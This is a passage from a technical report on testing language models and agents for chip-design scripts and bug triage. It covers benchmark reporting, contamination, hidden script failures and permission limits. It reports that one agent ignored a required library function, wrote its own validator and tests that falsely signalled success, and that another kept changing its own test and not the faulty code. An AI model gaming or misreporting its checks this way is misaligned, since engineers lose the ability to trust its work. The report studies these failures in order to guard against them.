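| Exact model version | in the detailed results, but not in the headline claims |
| Settings | temperature (how much the model varies its answers) for hard scripts, but not beside the five-attempt scores |
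| Attempts allowed | five for easy and medium scripts, one for hard ones |
| Number of items | tasks, questions and bugs, but not ratings |
| Confidence intervals | none |
| Rating procedure | the scale only |
| Example failures | sample outputs, with no explanation of how the team chose them |

The lack of intervals is normal. Arawjo cites a count of more than 400 papers presenting benchmarks, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

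A complete claim can be short. ChipNeMo's result on the easy Tcl tasks could be written as: "ChipNeMo-70B-Steer, with retrieved API descriptions, solved about 595 of 708 easy Tcl tasks in at least one of five attempts (84%, 95% interval 81% to 87%)." A reader can see from this that the tasks were easy and that a person or a program had to pick the working script from the five attempts.

Example failures are especially useful in a small test because the company can describe all of them. ChipNeMo with retrieval failed four of the 27 medium Tcl tasks. If all four tasks needed the same command, better documentation might fix the failures, but four unrelated failures would be harder to prevent.

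NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices in January 2026, including some for analyzing and reporting results. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published in July by an international network of government AI institutes, advises testers to write down what they want to measure and why before they start. It also advises them to record every change to the prompts or scoring rules, the reason for it, and its effect on the results. The guide is for outside evaluators who use existing tests, but a company that writes its own tests needs such a record even more. If the company rewrote the prompt ten times for its own model and once for a competitor's, the difference in scores partly reflects the extra work on the prompt.

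### What outsiders can check

An outsider who can't see the test items can still check whether a company's numbers are consistent. The published tables were enough to trace ChipNeMo's claims and estimate 20 ratings per model. Outsiders can also repeat any public tests the company ran. Liu and colleagues report that LLaMA2-70B solved 28.0% of Chen and colleagues' Python exercises. Both the model and the exercises are public, so anyone can test whether they get a similar score. That would check the team's testing software, but not the private tasks or the people who rated the answers.

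A company can let readers check more of its results without revealing any test items. It can publish a table with one row per task and a pass or fail for each model, identifying the tasks only by number and difficulty. Readers could then make their own paired comparisons. A similar table of ratings, with raters identified by number, would show how many ratings there were and how well the raters agreed. The company can also publish a checksum of the test file before it runs any model. An auditor who later sees the file can confirm that nobody removed awkward items after seeing the results.

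None of this shows whether the test items are any good. Someone independent has to read them to judge that. A company can bring in outside testers under a confidentiality agreement. The testers can draw a random sample of bugs or script requests after the company has fixed its choice of model, watch the test run on the company's computers, and rate some outputs themselves. The testers should disclose who paid them and whether the company could block their findings, because the public would still have to trust them.

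Another option is a neutral test site. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a programme in which dataset owners submit their data with a task, and NIST tests models on it without releasing the data. NIST publishes each model's scores with a measure of uncertainty. The programme started in July 2026 with three tests and results for one model, and will accept very few new tests in its first phase. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first tests cover quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos, and NIST protects submitted data as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material.

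A set of bug reports with reference summaries might suit this programme, if the company's lawyers allowed the reports to be shared outside the company. A script test would be harder, because NIST would need a licence for the design tool and a copy of any internal library. The programme tests only models that somebody submits, so it may not include the one a company wants to buy. NIST also warns that results on the current tasks may not carry over to new data.

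A company could instead release disguised items. Examples with placeholder names, like those NVIDIA printed, can't be run. A small invented library that works like the internal one would be more useful, with its own documentation, a toy layout and automatic checks. A request to count the flip-flops in a rectangle would become a request to count cells of an invented type, and outsiders could run the script that any model wrote. The company would have to test the same models on the original and disguised tasks and publish both sets of scores. If a model fails on the real library but does well on the invented one, the disguise has made the tasks easier.

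## What public benchmarks can and cannot replace

Public tests save a company the work of writing its own test questions, and anyone can reproduce the results. But a company that chooses a model by its public score needs that score to predict how well the model will work with the company's own tools and documents. The evidence on whether it does is mixed, and much depends on whether the model can find out how those tools work.

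### Do public scores predict private ones?

ChipNeMo's results show that public scores can be badly misleading. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 beat ChipNeMo by 67.0% to 30.5% on HumanEval, Chen and colleagues' Python exercises, and by 43.5% to 27.6% on the Verilog problems of VerilogEval-Human. But GPT-4 couldn't use NVIDIA's Python library because it didn't know which functions the library has.

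The models that Changxin tested for ZhuLong could look up functions and try them out, so gaps in their knowledge mattered less. Liu and colleagues still found that the six models did not rank strictly as they do on public coding leaderboards. They think this is because EDA scripts use rare functions and depend on the state of the open design. They don't measure how far the two rankings differ, and the ranking on the same tasks changed again in November under different test conditions.

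By contrast, *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), which tests agents on drawing the layout of a given analog circuit, ranked general-purpose agents in broadly the order its developers expected from the agents' coding ability. The agents used open-source tools and had the documentation at hand, which makes the task more like ordinary programming.

PDAGENT-BENCH, the layout test by Li and colleagues, allows a more exact comparison because the same 11 models wrote scripts for two competing commercial tools and answered questions about chip layout. The table gives the rank correlation for each pair of tests, calculated from the published scores. A value of 1 means two tests rank the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

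| Pair of tests | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Scripts for Cadence's Innovus and for Synopsys' IC Compiler II | 0.9 |
| Layout questions and Innovus scripts | 0.8 |
| Layout questions and IC Compiler II scripts | 0.7 |

Four models scored below 15% on both IC Compiler II and Innovus, and the other seven scored above 20% on both. A public script test can therefore help a company rule out weak models before it uses experts' time on a private test. It is less useful for choosing among the stronger models. DeepSeek-Chat and Claude Opus 4.7 each solved about 34% of the IC Compiler II tasks, but DeepSeek-Chat solved 25.6% of the Innovus tasks, compared with 36.7% for Claude Opus 4.7.

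These correlations are probably higher than a company would find between a public test and its own library, which nobody outside the company discusses. Engineers discuss both commercial tools on public forums, so a model that has learned one has probably also learned some of the other.

Even if public benchmark scores correlate well with results on a company's own tasks, they don't necessarily predict the percentage of those tasks a model will solve. The models in PDAGENT-BENCH wrote their scripts without looking anything up, and the best one got fewer than half right. Changxin's agents had documentation and a sandbox, and they solved more than three quarters of their tasks. A company whose engineers use an agent with both should expect a closed-book score to underestimate its success rate, but it can't tell by how much without testing the agent on its own tasks.

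### Are domain-adapted models still worth training?

Changxin's results weakened the case for domain-adapted models, because a general model solved most tasks once it could search the documentation and run its code. *AnalogLayoutWorld* directly compares a specialized agent with general ones. NovaSilicon, the Shanghai start-up that created the test, entered its own analog layout agent, Novara. Every agent made three attempts at each of the 40 tasks, with three hours per attempt.

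| Agent | Layout obeys the manufacturing rules | Layout matches the circuit | Passes all simulations | Meets every criterion | Overall score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novara | 97.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 0.815 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.2% | 98.3% | 82.5% | 70.8% | 0.748 |
| GLM-5.3 | 80.0% | 69.2% | 42.5% | 35.0% | 0.478 |

Novara met every criterion in 87 of 120 attempts, practically tying with GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, which did so in 85. GPT-6 Astra's layouts passed the simulations more often, but more of them then failed rules about the block's shape. Novara did much better on a measure of engineering quality, which includes how well paired devices match. NovaSilicon developed both Novara and the test, so the two may reflect the same priorities.

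The company reports a much larger lead in floorplanning, deciding where the big blocks of a chip go. Its floorplanning agent scored 57.97, about 1.9 times GPT-6 Astra's score, according to 机器之心's *自研Agent两场实测均分超过GPT-6，NovaSilicon首提CDK，Fabless之后是Designless？* (2026). Both of the company's agents are complete systems, so their leads may come as much from tools and instructions as from any special training of the language model.

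The result matters most to companies that can't send designs to an outside provider. Novara runs entirely on NovaSilicon's own computers. GLM-5.3, the best general model the team could run there, met every criterion half as often as Novara. For these companies, specialization may be worth far more than the near tie with GPT-6 Astra suggests.

Written instructions can also give a model the company's knowledge. For the part of PDAGENT-BENCH in which an agent must complete a whole layout, Li and colleagues wrote "skill packs" with reference scripts, advice on settings and debugging guides from senior engineers. Without the packs, the agent failed at early stages such as setting up the design, but with them it finished all three designs in the paper's main results, with signals arriving on time and no violations of the manufacturing rules. Writing instructions costs less than training, and engineers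 can correct an instruction the day they find it wrong. But the packs contain scripts for the same tool and manufacturing process used in the test, so the result is weak evidence of how the agent would do on a tool without written instructions.

Training on chip text has also become harder to combine with the abilities that make current models good. In ChipNeMo, Liu and colleagues report that training LLaMA2-Chat, which already followed instructions, directly on chip text damaged its ability to respond to requests so badly that the model was useless for their tasks. They had to start from the base model and add the chat training afterwards. A company training a model on chip text today would have to either recreate the much more extensive training that lets a 2026 model work as an agent, or find a way to add chip knowledge without damaging that ability.

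Documentation still can't supply some of the knowledge an agent needs. ZhuLong failed 34 of its 158 tasks, and in 12 of those failures the agent had broken an undocumented rule of the tool. In one, it had to delete shapes from a layout and passed an ordinary Python list to the function that selects them. The function accepted the list without an error but left the tool's internal selection empty, so the delete command failed. The agent ran its code five more times and kept changing its own test instead of the list. Experienced engineers' working scripts follow many such rules, and a model could learn them from training or from examples in its prompt.

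Some vendors still expect specialized models to be worthwhile. ChipAgents, which sells AI agents for chip design, is developing a chip design model with NVIDIA (Tolomia, 2026, *ChipAgents was raising $60 million as it expanded its partnership with Nvidia*, Quartz). NVIDIA (2026) says that its Nemotron 3 Ultra leads the open models at writing RTL when it works inside ACE-RTL, an agent built for that job. A company without the budget to develop a model can start by giving a general model its documentation, a sandbox and written instructions. It needs to consider training only if the remaining failures come from missing knowledge that it can't supply in those ways.

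### The newest public tests

The older RTL tests no longer separate good models from very good ones. ChipAgents (2025) announced in January that its agent had solved 152 of the 156 tasks in the second version of VerilogEval. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cite this kind of saturation as a reason for building ChipBench, a harder test with 44 realistic modules and 89 debugging cases. Other new tests cover more of an engineer's work, and the latest require an agent to produce a finished layout.

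| Test | Published | What the model or agent does | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDP | June 2025 | writes, changes, debugs and explains Verilog code (783 problems) | best model 34% on code |
| PDAGENT-BENCH | June 2026 | answers questions, writes tool scripts, completes layouts (353 tasks) | best model 45.5% and 42.2% on layout scripts |
| Build-a-Chip-Bench | October 2026 | carries out the complete design flow | best agent 16.6% |
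| AnalogLayoutWorld | November 2026 | draws the layout of a given analog circuit (40 tasks) | best agent 72.5% |
| IC-Atlas | November 2026 | turns a specification into a layout (33 tasks) | six agents together 25.0% on digital circuits, 35.2% on analog |

CVDP is NVIDIA's successor to VerilogEval. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how about 35 hardware engineers wrote 1,313 problems from scratch, of which 783 passed the quality checks. The 34% is an average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, which solved 48% of the problems that require writing RTL from a specification but only 6% of those that require writing a testbench's checking code. Newer results appear on LBC-bench, a public leaderboard that the industry group Si2 launched in July 2026. According to *Introducing the LBC-bench Leaderboard* (Berke, 2026), model makers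 submit their own results, and a badge marks those that have been independently verified.

Two CVDP scores may not cover the same problems. About a third of the problems involve testbenches or assertions and need a commercial Cadence simulator. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026), which describes a system for writing RTL, reports results on only 302 of the 783 problems. The rest needed the Cadence simulator, an agent that can use tools, or text comparison. Licensing can therefore limit who can run even a public test.

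PDAGENT-BENCH is the closest of these tests to a layout engineer's work. Of its 353 tasks, 263 come from scripts, timing reports and error reports that Li and colleagues collected in their own chip projects. The table shows the best score among the 11 models with one attempt per task.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on chip layout | 90 | 82.6% |
| Finding the cause of a design problem | 21 | 76.2% |
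| Understanding tool reports | 11 | 74.6% |
| Static timing analysis | 11 | 72.7% |
| Scripts that check whether two versions of a design are equivalent | 22 | 81.8% |
| Scripts for late changes to a design | 10 | 50.0% |
| Layout scripts for IC Compiler II | 88 | 45.5% |
| Layout scripts for Innovus | 90 | 42.2% |

The remaining ten tasks are complete layouts, which have no single percentage score. Public tests can be as small as private ones. The best timing score is eight correct out of 11, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 90%. The tested models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since.

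NVIDIA and ChipAgents released Build-a-Chip-Bench on 14 October 2026. The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design* reports that, according to ChipAgents, the best agent used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and scored 16.6%. ChipAgents' chief executive, William Wang, said the test was harder than earlier ones because it covers the whole design flow. 华尔街见闻's *报道：英伟达、ChipAgents推出AI芯片设计评测*, a Chinese summary of the article, adds that he declined to say whether NVIDIA is an investor or a customer. ChipAgents sells agents for this work, so it benefits from a test on which general agents do poorly and its own products could later do well. The score may still be accurate, but buyers should look for results from somebody who sells neither agents nor chips.

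*IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) has 24 digital and 9 analog tasks. The agent chooses the circuit's structure and layout, and separate programs then check its function, physical rules, timing and power. Six agents attempted each task twice, for a total of 396 runs, and 72 of 288 digital submissions and 38 of 108 analog ones qualified. Some agents lost a working design while trying to improve it, and others failed to repair a fault they had already diagnosed. IC-Atlas therefore also scores the route to the final design. An agent gets more credit for reaching a good design early and loses credit if many of its intermediate versions don't work.

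The percentages in these tests are easy to misread. The 25.0% for IC-Atlas is an average across six agents, while the 16.6% for Build-a-Chip-Bench is the best agent's score. On *AnalogLayoutWorld*, the general agents met every criterion in 21.3% of attempts on average, although GPT-6 Astra did so in 70.8%. The average depends heavily on how many weak agents the testers included.

A model can also do each step of a flow well and still score low on the complete flow. If a flow has ten steps and the model gets each one right 85% of the time, it completes the whole flow only about 20% of the time. A company that wants a model to write single scripts, which an engineer then checks, learns little from that 20%.

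### Contamination of public tests

Models may have seen a public test during training, and the contamination rates of nearly 100% that VeriContaminated reported for VerilogEval and RTLLM suggest that many have. Outsiders can't search a commercial model's training data, so they have to rely on indirect signs, such as the model giving nearly the same answer every time or assigning unusually high probability to the exact wording of an item. Both signs are less reliable for short hardware exercises. There are only a few sensible ways to write a four-bit counter, so a model may write the same one every time without having seen the test.

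A high contamination rate also doesn't show how much contamination raised the score. Pinckney and colleagues cite a 63% score for GPT-4o on the second version of VerilogEval. Even if nearly all the problems were in its training data, the model still failed more than a third of them. To estimate the effect, a tester can change a detail in each exercise, such as asking for a counter that restarts after 11 instead of 12, and see whether the model does worse. A model that can do the task without relying on memorized answers should do about equally well on both versions.

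Newer benchmarks are designed to prevent contamination. CVDP uses newly written problems instead of ones collected from public code, and NVIDIA keeps the reference solutions out of the public release. But withholding the solutions makes the tests harder to check. *GateTruth* (2026) checks RTL tests by planting faults in a correct design and counting how many the test catches, which it can't do for CVDP without the correct designs. Such checks are worthwhile because reference solutions can be wrong. Among the tests it could examine, *GateTruth* found a divider whose reference solution failed its own testbench, so a model that wrote exactly the expected code would have failed the task.

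Another defence against contamination is to keep some tasks private. *ICLayout-Bench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 165 circuit layout tasks, some public and some private. The highest average score was 80.26 out of 100 on the public tasks and 67.01 on the private ones. Contamination could produce this gap, but so could harder private tasks. Difficulty seems more likely for now, because the benchmark appeared only in November 2026 and the models are very unlikely to have trained on it, though they may have seen some of the circuits. If the gap grows for models trained after that date, contamination becomes the more likely explanation. A company with its own private test can check for the same pattern by comparing each new model's gain on public tests with its gain on the private one.

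### What the public tests cover

None of these tests fully covers any of the three tasks. Complete-flow tests, including the one in *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), involve many scripts, but their scores do not separate script errors from poor design decisions. *OpenLayout* (2026) is more useful for testing script writing because part of it tests single commands and short scripts. Its developers took these tasks from scripts that had already produced working chips, and three senior engineers agreed on the reference answers.

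| Work | Closest public tests | What a company still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: general chip knowledge | PDAGENT-BENCH's questions | little, unless its methods are unusual |
| Chatbot: questions about documents or code | ORD-QA, CVDP's questions | search in its own documents, internal names, questions without an answer |
| Scripts for commercial tools | PDAGENT-BENCH, OpenLayout, iScript-Bench, EDA-Eval-PyAether | its own tool versions, designs and script conventions |
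| Scripts for an internal library | none | everything |
| Bugs: locating and repairing faults | HWE-Bench, ChipBench, CVDP's debugging problems | faults that involve its own blocks and tools |
| Bugs: summaries, assignees, duplicates, urgency | none for hardware | everything |

A public test may leave out the hardest part of the job. CVDP has 60 questions about RTL and testbenches, and the models of 2025 already scored between 68% and 89% on them. But each prompt contained just the code needed for the answer, so the models never had to search for it. An engineer who asks a chatbot about a block in a large chip seldom knows which files matter. OpenAI's o4-mini graded the answers and was also one of the models tested, and it gave its own answers the highest score on the RTL questions.

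Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved just over half of CVDP's 47 debugging problems. As with the questions, the prompt includes only the relevant files, while a real bug report may not even name the right block. A model that does badly on these problems is unlikely to do well on the company's bugs, but a good score doesn't show that it can find the right file, understand a long thread of comments or tell who should act next.

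## Checks before a script or summary is used

If a model solves 80% of its test tasks, an engineer can expect about one script in five to be wrong, and the score doesn't show which ones. How carefully the engineer should check a script depends on how easily an error could go unnoticed and how much damage it could do before someone finds it.

### From obvious failures to invisible ones

The table orders script failures by how hard they are to notice.

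| Failure | Example | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Invented command | calls a function that the tool doesn't have | an error at that line |
| Wrong argument type | passes an ordinary Python list to a function that needs the tool's own list type | usually an error, sometimes at a later line |
| Valid commands combined wrongly | looks for "high" in a queue's name when the request says the name must equal "priority" | a normal run with a wrong result |
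| Clean run that changes or hides the wrong thing | removes slow signals from the timing analysis | a normal run and a better-looking report |

The examples in the second and third rows come from ZhuLong, Changxin's script-writing agent. Liu and colleagues sorted its 34 failed tasks by cause. In 13, the agent never finished a script, mostly because it ran out of time on a long task, but in a few cases because it used up its message allowance searching for the right command. These failures waste time, but they leave no finished script for anyone to use.

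Another 12 failures came from breaking the undocumented rules mentioned earlier. One script drew a rectangle with a function that works only when the tool's graphical window is active, instead of using one that draws directly on the design. In the remaining nine, every command was valid and the script ran without an error, but the result was wrong. Liu and colleagues consider these harder to detect because each call looks correct by itself. They don't list invented commands as a cause, presumably because the agent could search the documentation and run its code.

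*How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) lists errors in generated Verilog in a similar order, with syntax errors first, then violations of rules that tools can check without simulation, and finally functional errors, which only a testbench reveals.

Changxin's hidden tests caught the nine wrong combinations, but an engineer with a new request has no hidden test. Scripts that pass their test but damage something else count as successes, so an analysis of failed tasks can't find them. Some of ZhuLong's 124 successes may contain such errors.

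### Why a model's own tests are weak evidence

Agents often test a script before they hand it over. In two of ZhuLong's failures, these tests were no help or gave false reassurance.

One was the shape-deletion task described earlier, in which the agent kept changing its own test code instead of the faulty call. The tool had reported only that it failed to delete the selected figures, not that the wrong kind of list was the cause.

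In the other task, the agent was required to use the library function checkViewList to validate a list of views (representations of a circuit, such as its schematic or layout). Instead, it wrote its own validator in plain Python, along with tests that printed "All assertions passed". The hidden test used a different configuration, and the validator returned an error message instead of the correct answer, "VALID".

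If a model misreads a request, it will probably write a test based on the same misreading. The script can then pass even though it does the wrong thing. These tests are still useful for finding crashes.

Simple checks based on the request would have caught both errors. A text search for "checkViewList" would have shown that the script never called it, and counting the shapes before and after the run would have shown that they were still there. An engineer can write such checks before seeing the script, and the agent should not have permission to edit them.

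Even an independent test becomes weaker evidence if the agent repeatedly sees the results. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) warns that an agent with full access to test failures may fit its RTL to those tests instead of to the intended design. The paper recommends changing details of the test setup to see whether the design still passes. For scripts, a company could keep one test design away from the agent and use it only for the final check.

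### A constructed example: the wildcard that hides slow paths

Suppose a block has 12 configuration registers that software sets before the block starts and doesn't change afterwards. Their signals have plenty of time to arrive, so an engineer asks for a script that excludes them from static timing analysis. The model writes one line:

```tcl
set_false_path -from [get_cells cfg_*]
```

This command creates a timing exception, an instruction to treat certain paths differently. It turns off the checks for signals that arrive too late or too early, according to *set_false_path*, a manual page for Microchip's design tool. The asterisk is a wildcard that matches any ending. The names of all 12 configuration registers begin with "cfg_", but so do the names of 40 registers that carry new data in every clock cycle.

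The table compares the timing reports from before the change, after a correct exception, and after the model's exception. All the numbers are invented.

| | Before | Exception for the 12 registers | Exception for cfg_* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers covered | 0 | 12 | 52 |
| Paths analyzed | 16,000 | 15,760 | 14,900 |
| Paths reported as too slow | 30 | 22 | 3 |
| Time to spare on the slowest path | −0.21 ns | −0.21 ns | −0.02 ns |

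The model's script makes the timing look much better without making any signal faster, because it hides 19 paths that matter and are too slow. If the engineer fixes the three slow paths still in the report, the report will be clean, but the chip may still fail.

The damage can grow in the next round of layout, because synthesis and layout software also follow these exceptions (McLellan, 2013, *Don’t Shoot Yourself in the Foot With Timing Exceptions*). The software may stop speeding up the 860 paths that the wildcard wrongly covers, so more of them could become too slow without appearing in any report.

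Models seem to handle false paths poorly. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026), a survey, gives results for LLM4SDC, a system that writes timing constraints from English specifications. The system's syntax was almost perfect, and it scored 0.93 for preserving the meaning of the specification. But its accuracy on false paths was only 0.67, and a syntax check would catch hardly any of those errors.

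Engineers also use wildcards in these commands. *Enhancing SDC Verification in SoCs*, a Samsung poster by Baek, Hong and colleagues, contains a false-path command with the pattern "ic_enable*". A checklist on Cadence's community site includes a question about whether engineers are sure the wildcard in such a command is correct.

### Three checks that would catch it

The quickest check is to count what the pattern matches. The engineer expected 12 registers, and the tool finds 52. Some tools report an exception's coverage automatically, but the percentage can be misleading. AMD's *report_exceptions* defines coverage as the number of pins that an exception reaches compared with the number it names. If all 52 registers are the start of real paths, coverage is 100%, even though 40 of them shouldn't be there. According to AMD's *Reviewing Constraints Coverage* (2025), the tool also warns about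 large constraints, but only when they refer to more than 1,000 objects. Altera's *Report Exceptions and Exceptions Reachability* describes a similar percentage and treats a low value as a sign that an exception may be too broad. With either tool, the engineer still has to compare the number of registers matched with the number the request implies.

Counting matches also catches a pattern that matches nothing, for example because of a spelling error. *Timing exceptions*, an engineer's tutorial on billauer.co.il, warns that the tool may give no message when this happens.

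Another check is to compare the timing reports from before and after the change. A program lists every path that has disappeared and groups them by starting register. In the example, it would list 860 of the missing paths under the names of the 40 data registers. *Timing Analysis Agent* (2025) describes industrial reports with more than 16,000 paths each, too many to compare by eye. If the layout hasn't changed, a new false path can't make any signal faster, so any improvement in the report comes from paths that the tool no longer checks.

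Finally, someone who knows the circuit should review every exception, along with the written reason for it and the full list of registers it covers. The designer who wrote the RTL is usually the right person, because a timing engineer may not know which registers stay constant. McLellan cautions that very few signals are truly static and that many change occasionally, for example during manufacturing tests, so the reviewer should confirm that even the 12 intended registers stay constant.

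Such a review is feasible, because *GLS Shift Over Through Timing Constraint Verification*, by Telang, Sharma and other engineers from Samsung and Cadence, gives a typical count of about 15 false-path constraints per block. The review has to be repeated when the RTL changes, because the wildcard will also cover any new register whose name begins with "cfg_".

### Why sign-off may not catch it

*The Dawn of Agentic EDA*, a 2025 survey, defends the use of language models in chip design by pointing out that they don't decide whether a chip passes sign-off. They only write candidate scripts, which must get past a compiler, a timing tool and a checker for manufacturing rules. This is a good argument for a script that moves cells, because the timing tool measures the effect of the move, but it fails for a script that sets which paths the timing tool ignores, because the tool won't check those paths.

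Telang and colleagues write that static timing analysis cannot by itself verify that the constraints are correct or complete. Adding a stricter constraint to a path declared false usually won't help, because, according to billauer.co.il, the false path generally overrides other timing requirements, whichever command comes first. McLellan explains that if engineers forget to declare an exception, the software does unnecessary work on a path that doesn't matter, but if they declare a wrong one, the chip may pass every check and still not work.

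Engineers also simulate the finished network of gates with realistic delays. This gate-level simulation can reveal a slow path only if a test sends a signal along it under the right conditions. Telang and colleagues report that it often misses paths wrongly declared false. Baek and colleagues report that on one Samsung block with 387 paths under timing exceptions, gate-level simulation originally covered 0.3% of those paths. Better test selection raised coverage to 60%.

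Telang and colleagues propose checking the constraints in simulation, before layout. For each path declared false, the simulator inserts an unknown value for a set time, such as ten clock cycles, and checks whether it affects the destination. In the example, unknown values from the 40 data registers would spread into the block and trigger a violation. The team tried the method on several projects and found errors that earlier checks had missed. In one case, the constraints listed two synchronized clocks as unrelated, which can remove the paths between them from timing analysis. The method needs tests that exercise the paths being checked. It also depends on Cadence's tools, and some of the team work for Cadence, so results from an independent user would be valuable.

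### Linking each claim to its source

Nobody can run a bug summary to see whether it works. The most practical substitute is a link from each claim to the comment it came from, so that a reader can check an important claim in seconds. The sample bug that Liu and colleagues print for ChipNeMo has a description and three comments. With links added, some of the model's claims would look like this:

| Claim | Linked source | Does the source support it? |
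|---|---|---|
| Measure at five levels of activity | description | yes |
| Future chips will probably need the same measurement | comment 2 | yes |
| The data needs to be broken down by module | description | no, the engineer wrote only that it would help |
| User B should act next | comment 3 | yes, User A asks User B for a list of needs |

A program can confirm that every linked comment exists and list the comments that no claim refers to. A person or a tested model grader has to judge whether a comment supports a claim, because a program can't do that reliably, as the third row shows.

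Links to comments don't reveal everything that is missing. If User B hasn't answered comment 3, for example, there is no comment to link to. The system could show the latest comment and any unanswered question next to the summary, without using the language model. If a model summarizes a long thread in stages, it has to keep the comment numbers through every stage, or the links in the final summary will be guesses.

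A suggested assignee should come with a reason someone can check, such as the current list of module owners or a comment in which the person took on the work. An old bug fix is a weaker reason, because the engineer who made it may have moved to another project.

Few readers will open every link, so the company also needs an engineer to compare a random sample of summaries with the full threads. A small sample can miss serious errors. A sample of 30 would include no summaries with serious errors about 4% of the time if one summary in ten had such an error, and about 55% of the time if one in fifty did. Engineers can check additional summaries of urgent bugs, but they should keep these out of the random sample to avoid biasing the estimated error rate.

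### Missed bugs and needless alerts

Some errors create far more work than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model reads 1,000 new bug reports, 20 of them severe, and alerts an engineer to those it considers severe. A needless alert takes half an hour to deal with, and a missed severe bug adds 200 hours of work when somebody finds it later. The company can choose among three settings.

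| Setting | Severe bugs missed | Needless alerts | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few alerts | 6 | 20 | 97.4% | 1,210 hours |
| More alerts | 2 | 150 | 84.8% | 475 hours |
| Very many alerts | 1 | 600 | 39.9% | 500 hours |

The most accurate setting is by far the most expensive, because accuracy treats a missed severe bug and a needless alert as equal errors. If the model can estimate the probability p that a bug is severe, an alert is worthwhile when the expected cost of staying silent is higher:

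$$200\,p > 0.5\,(1-p), \quad \text{so } p > \frac{0.5}{200.5} \approx 0.25\%$$

With these figures, the system should alert an engineer even if the bug has only a one in 400 chance of being severe. The best setting depends on the figures. If a missed bug took 2,000 hours, the setting with very many alerts would take the least time, at 2,300 hours compared with 4,075 for the middle one.

The calculation assumes that engineers read every alert with equal care, which is unlikely when 600 of them are needless. If engineers overlooked three of the 19 severe bugs among the alerts, the third setting would take 1,100 hours instead of 500. Synopsys similarly says that if software for checking timing constraints gives engineers too many warnings, they have to go back to reviewing the constraints by hand. A company should therefore measure how many severe bugs its engineers act on, as well as how many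 the model flags.

### Trials in daily work

A test set can't show what happens after engineers start to rely on a tool. NVIDIA's ChipNeMo team could have measured this through its interface for running and correcting scripts. The team also gave engineers a feedback form for comparing models, but the paper doesn't report the number of corrections or the form's results.

A trial should record at least whether each script ran unchanged, how long the engineer spent correcting it, and whether somebody later found an error. The last item matters most. Suppose engineers request 100 scripts in a month. Seventy work and save 20 minutes each. Another 25 obviously fail and waste 15 minutes each. The other five contain errors that nobody notices at first and that later take four hours each to trace. The engineers save 1,400 minutes and lose 1,575, a net loss of about three hours. A survey after the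 first week would probably not reveal this loss, because most engineers would have received working scripts and few of the hidden errors would have surfaced.

The company could estimate the time saved by randomly assigning comparable requests to engineers with and without the tool. Asking people how much time they think they saved is easier but much less reliable.

What chip companies have published in 2025 and 2026 falls short of such a trial. The table separates measurements from company statements.

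| Company | Reported result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Changxin | ZhuLong solved 12 of 20 tasks in open design sessions | measured, but on selected tasks |
| Samsung | a smaller set of tests cut verification of one block from 27 hours to 10 | measured, but with older machine learning, not a language model |
| NVIDIA | more than 30,000 engineers use a coding assistant, and ChipNeMo routes bug reports | statements about use, without error rates |
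| NVIDIA | its Vera processor runs two verification tools 1.5 times as fast as an AMD processor | company's early tests of hardware, not of a model |
| OpenAI | its models helped cut the area of one kind of multiplier by 56% | company statement about one circuit |

The Vera figure comes from Burt (2026), *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents*. In the same article, NVIDIA's Tim Costa says AI lets engineers run physical and design-rule checks more often. That could well improve chips, but he gives no measurements of how often a generated script or bug summary is wrong.

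OpenAI developed the Jalapeño chip with Broadcom to run its models. According to 宁 (2026), in *大模型涉足半导体设计，EDA会“颤抖”吗？*, language models sped up verification and helped optimize the design, while commercial tools handled sign-off. TSMC has manufactured the chip, and OpenAI is testing samples in its laboratory. 宁 contrasts this with a prototype design that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 produced in 48 hours with open-source tools and no human help. Nobody has manufactured that chip or independently reproduced the work, and Moonshot AI calls it an early proof of concept. If the design software was set to ignore a timing error, nobody can discover the error without a physical chip.

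### Permissions in proportion to harm

A company can give a model more freedom where mistakes are easy to undo, and review its scripts more closely where mistakes could spread to other people's work.

| Permission | Examples | Approval | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only queries | count flip-flops, list slow paths, draft a bug summary | none for each script | an account that can't change the design |
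| Edits to a copy | move cells, delete labels, try a timing exception | required before anyone uses the result | a list of every difference from the original |
| Edits to the live design | make the same changes in the shared design | an engineer approves the exact script and its effects | a saved version and a tested way to restore it |

The tool should enforce these limits through the account that runs the script. An instruction in the prompt not to change the design is much weaker, because a model may not follow it or may call a command with unexpected side effects. A script with read-only access can still return a wrong answer, so if an engineer will base an expensive decision on a count, somebody should check the count by another method.

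ZhuLong's sandbox and its open-session mode roughly match the lower and upper levels of risk. In an open session, a script can change a layout that the engineer hasn't saved, and the agent can't use its usual loop of repeated attempts, so mistakes are both more harmful and harder to correct. Saving a copy before every run is a minimum precaution.

*The Dawn of Agentic EDA* recommends sandboxes with checkpoints, so that engineers can return to an earlier state after a destructive command. Checkpoints work well when a script deletes half the layout, because somebody will notice at once. They offer little protection against the false-path command, since engineers may rely on the misleading timing report for months before they notice the error.

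The false-path example also shows why permissions should depend on a script's effects and not on the type of file it changes. Once the command enters the shared constraints, it affects every later timing check, so it needs the same approval as an edit to the live design. A simple rule might treat the command as harmless because it doesn't move any wires.

A draft summary changes nothing in a bug database, and an engineer who receives the wrong bug can usually pass it on. But if a model closes a report as a duplicate or lowers its priority, people may stop looking at it. A company could let a model assign bugs automatically but require a person to confirm those two actions.

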